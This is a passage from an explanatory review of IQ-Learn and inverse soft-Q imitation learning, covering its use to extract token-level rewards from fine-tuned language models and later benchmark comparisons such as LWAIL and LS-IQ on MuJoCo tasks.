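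The formula for this variant has no checkpoint term. If the experiment followed the formula, the result should be compared with using the log-probability alone, and adding the soft values raised the win rate by 8 to 14 points over that baseline. In theory, the two rewards differ only by potential shaping and should lead to the same policy. The gap would then come from how training behaves, for example how strongly it drifts towards short answers.

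These experiments are good evidence that a fine-tuned model contains a useful training signal, but weaker evidence for the inverse operator, because the reward that worked best isn't the one the operator gives. Li and colleagues also give a single example of using the reward to locate an error. In a question about overtime pay, they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit while most other tokens kept similar rewards.

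### Recent comparisons and current use

Newer papers mostly use IQ-Learn as a baseline, and it often does poorly. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports weak results for IQ-Learn on Atari when the demonstration covers only a tenth of one life in the game, whereas the original tests used 20 full demonstrations.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared 15 methods on four MuJoCo tasks, each with one expert trajectory and a million steps of practice. IQ-Learn averaged 25.8 on a scale where the expert averages about 106. It scored 86 on Hopper but below 8 on each of the other three tasks. Behavioural cloning averaged 4.6, and the paper's new method, LWAIL, averaged 99.1. LWAIL first learns from random data which states are easy to reach from one another, then uses a Wasserstein distance to match the expert's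 states.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, IQ-Learn scored 2.5 on Half-Cheetah, where the expert scores 88, but Garg and colleagues had reported almost the expert's score from one demonstration. Missing actions may partly explain the gap. Yang and colleagues describe their expert data as states only, with actions added for some methods that need them, and IQ-Learn is known to do worse without actions. In the original tests, its score on Hopper with one demonstration fell from 3,546 to 2,507 when it was given only states. In the LS-IQ experiments, the variant without telescoping didn't converge on any task in the state-only setting.

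LS-IQ appears in the same comparison with an average of 88.2, but Yang and colleagues couldn't reproduce its results and took that number from the original paper, which used different experts. Scores for all these methods seem to depend heavily on implementation details, so a ranking from any one paper deserves caution.

Even so, IQ-Learn is no longer the best-performing method for imitation with practice. SPOIL has matched it on standard control tasks, and LWAIL did much better in the LWAIL paper's own tests. Researchers still use IQ-Learn when they want a reward as well as a policy. For example, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* used it in 2026 as a representative way to learn a reward model from expert trajectories.
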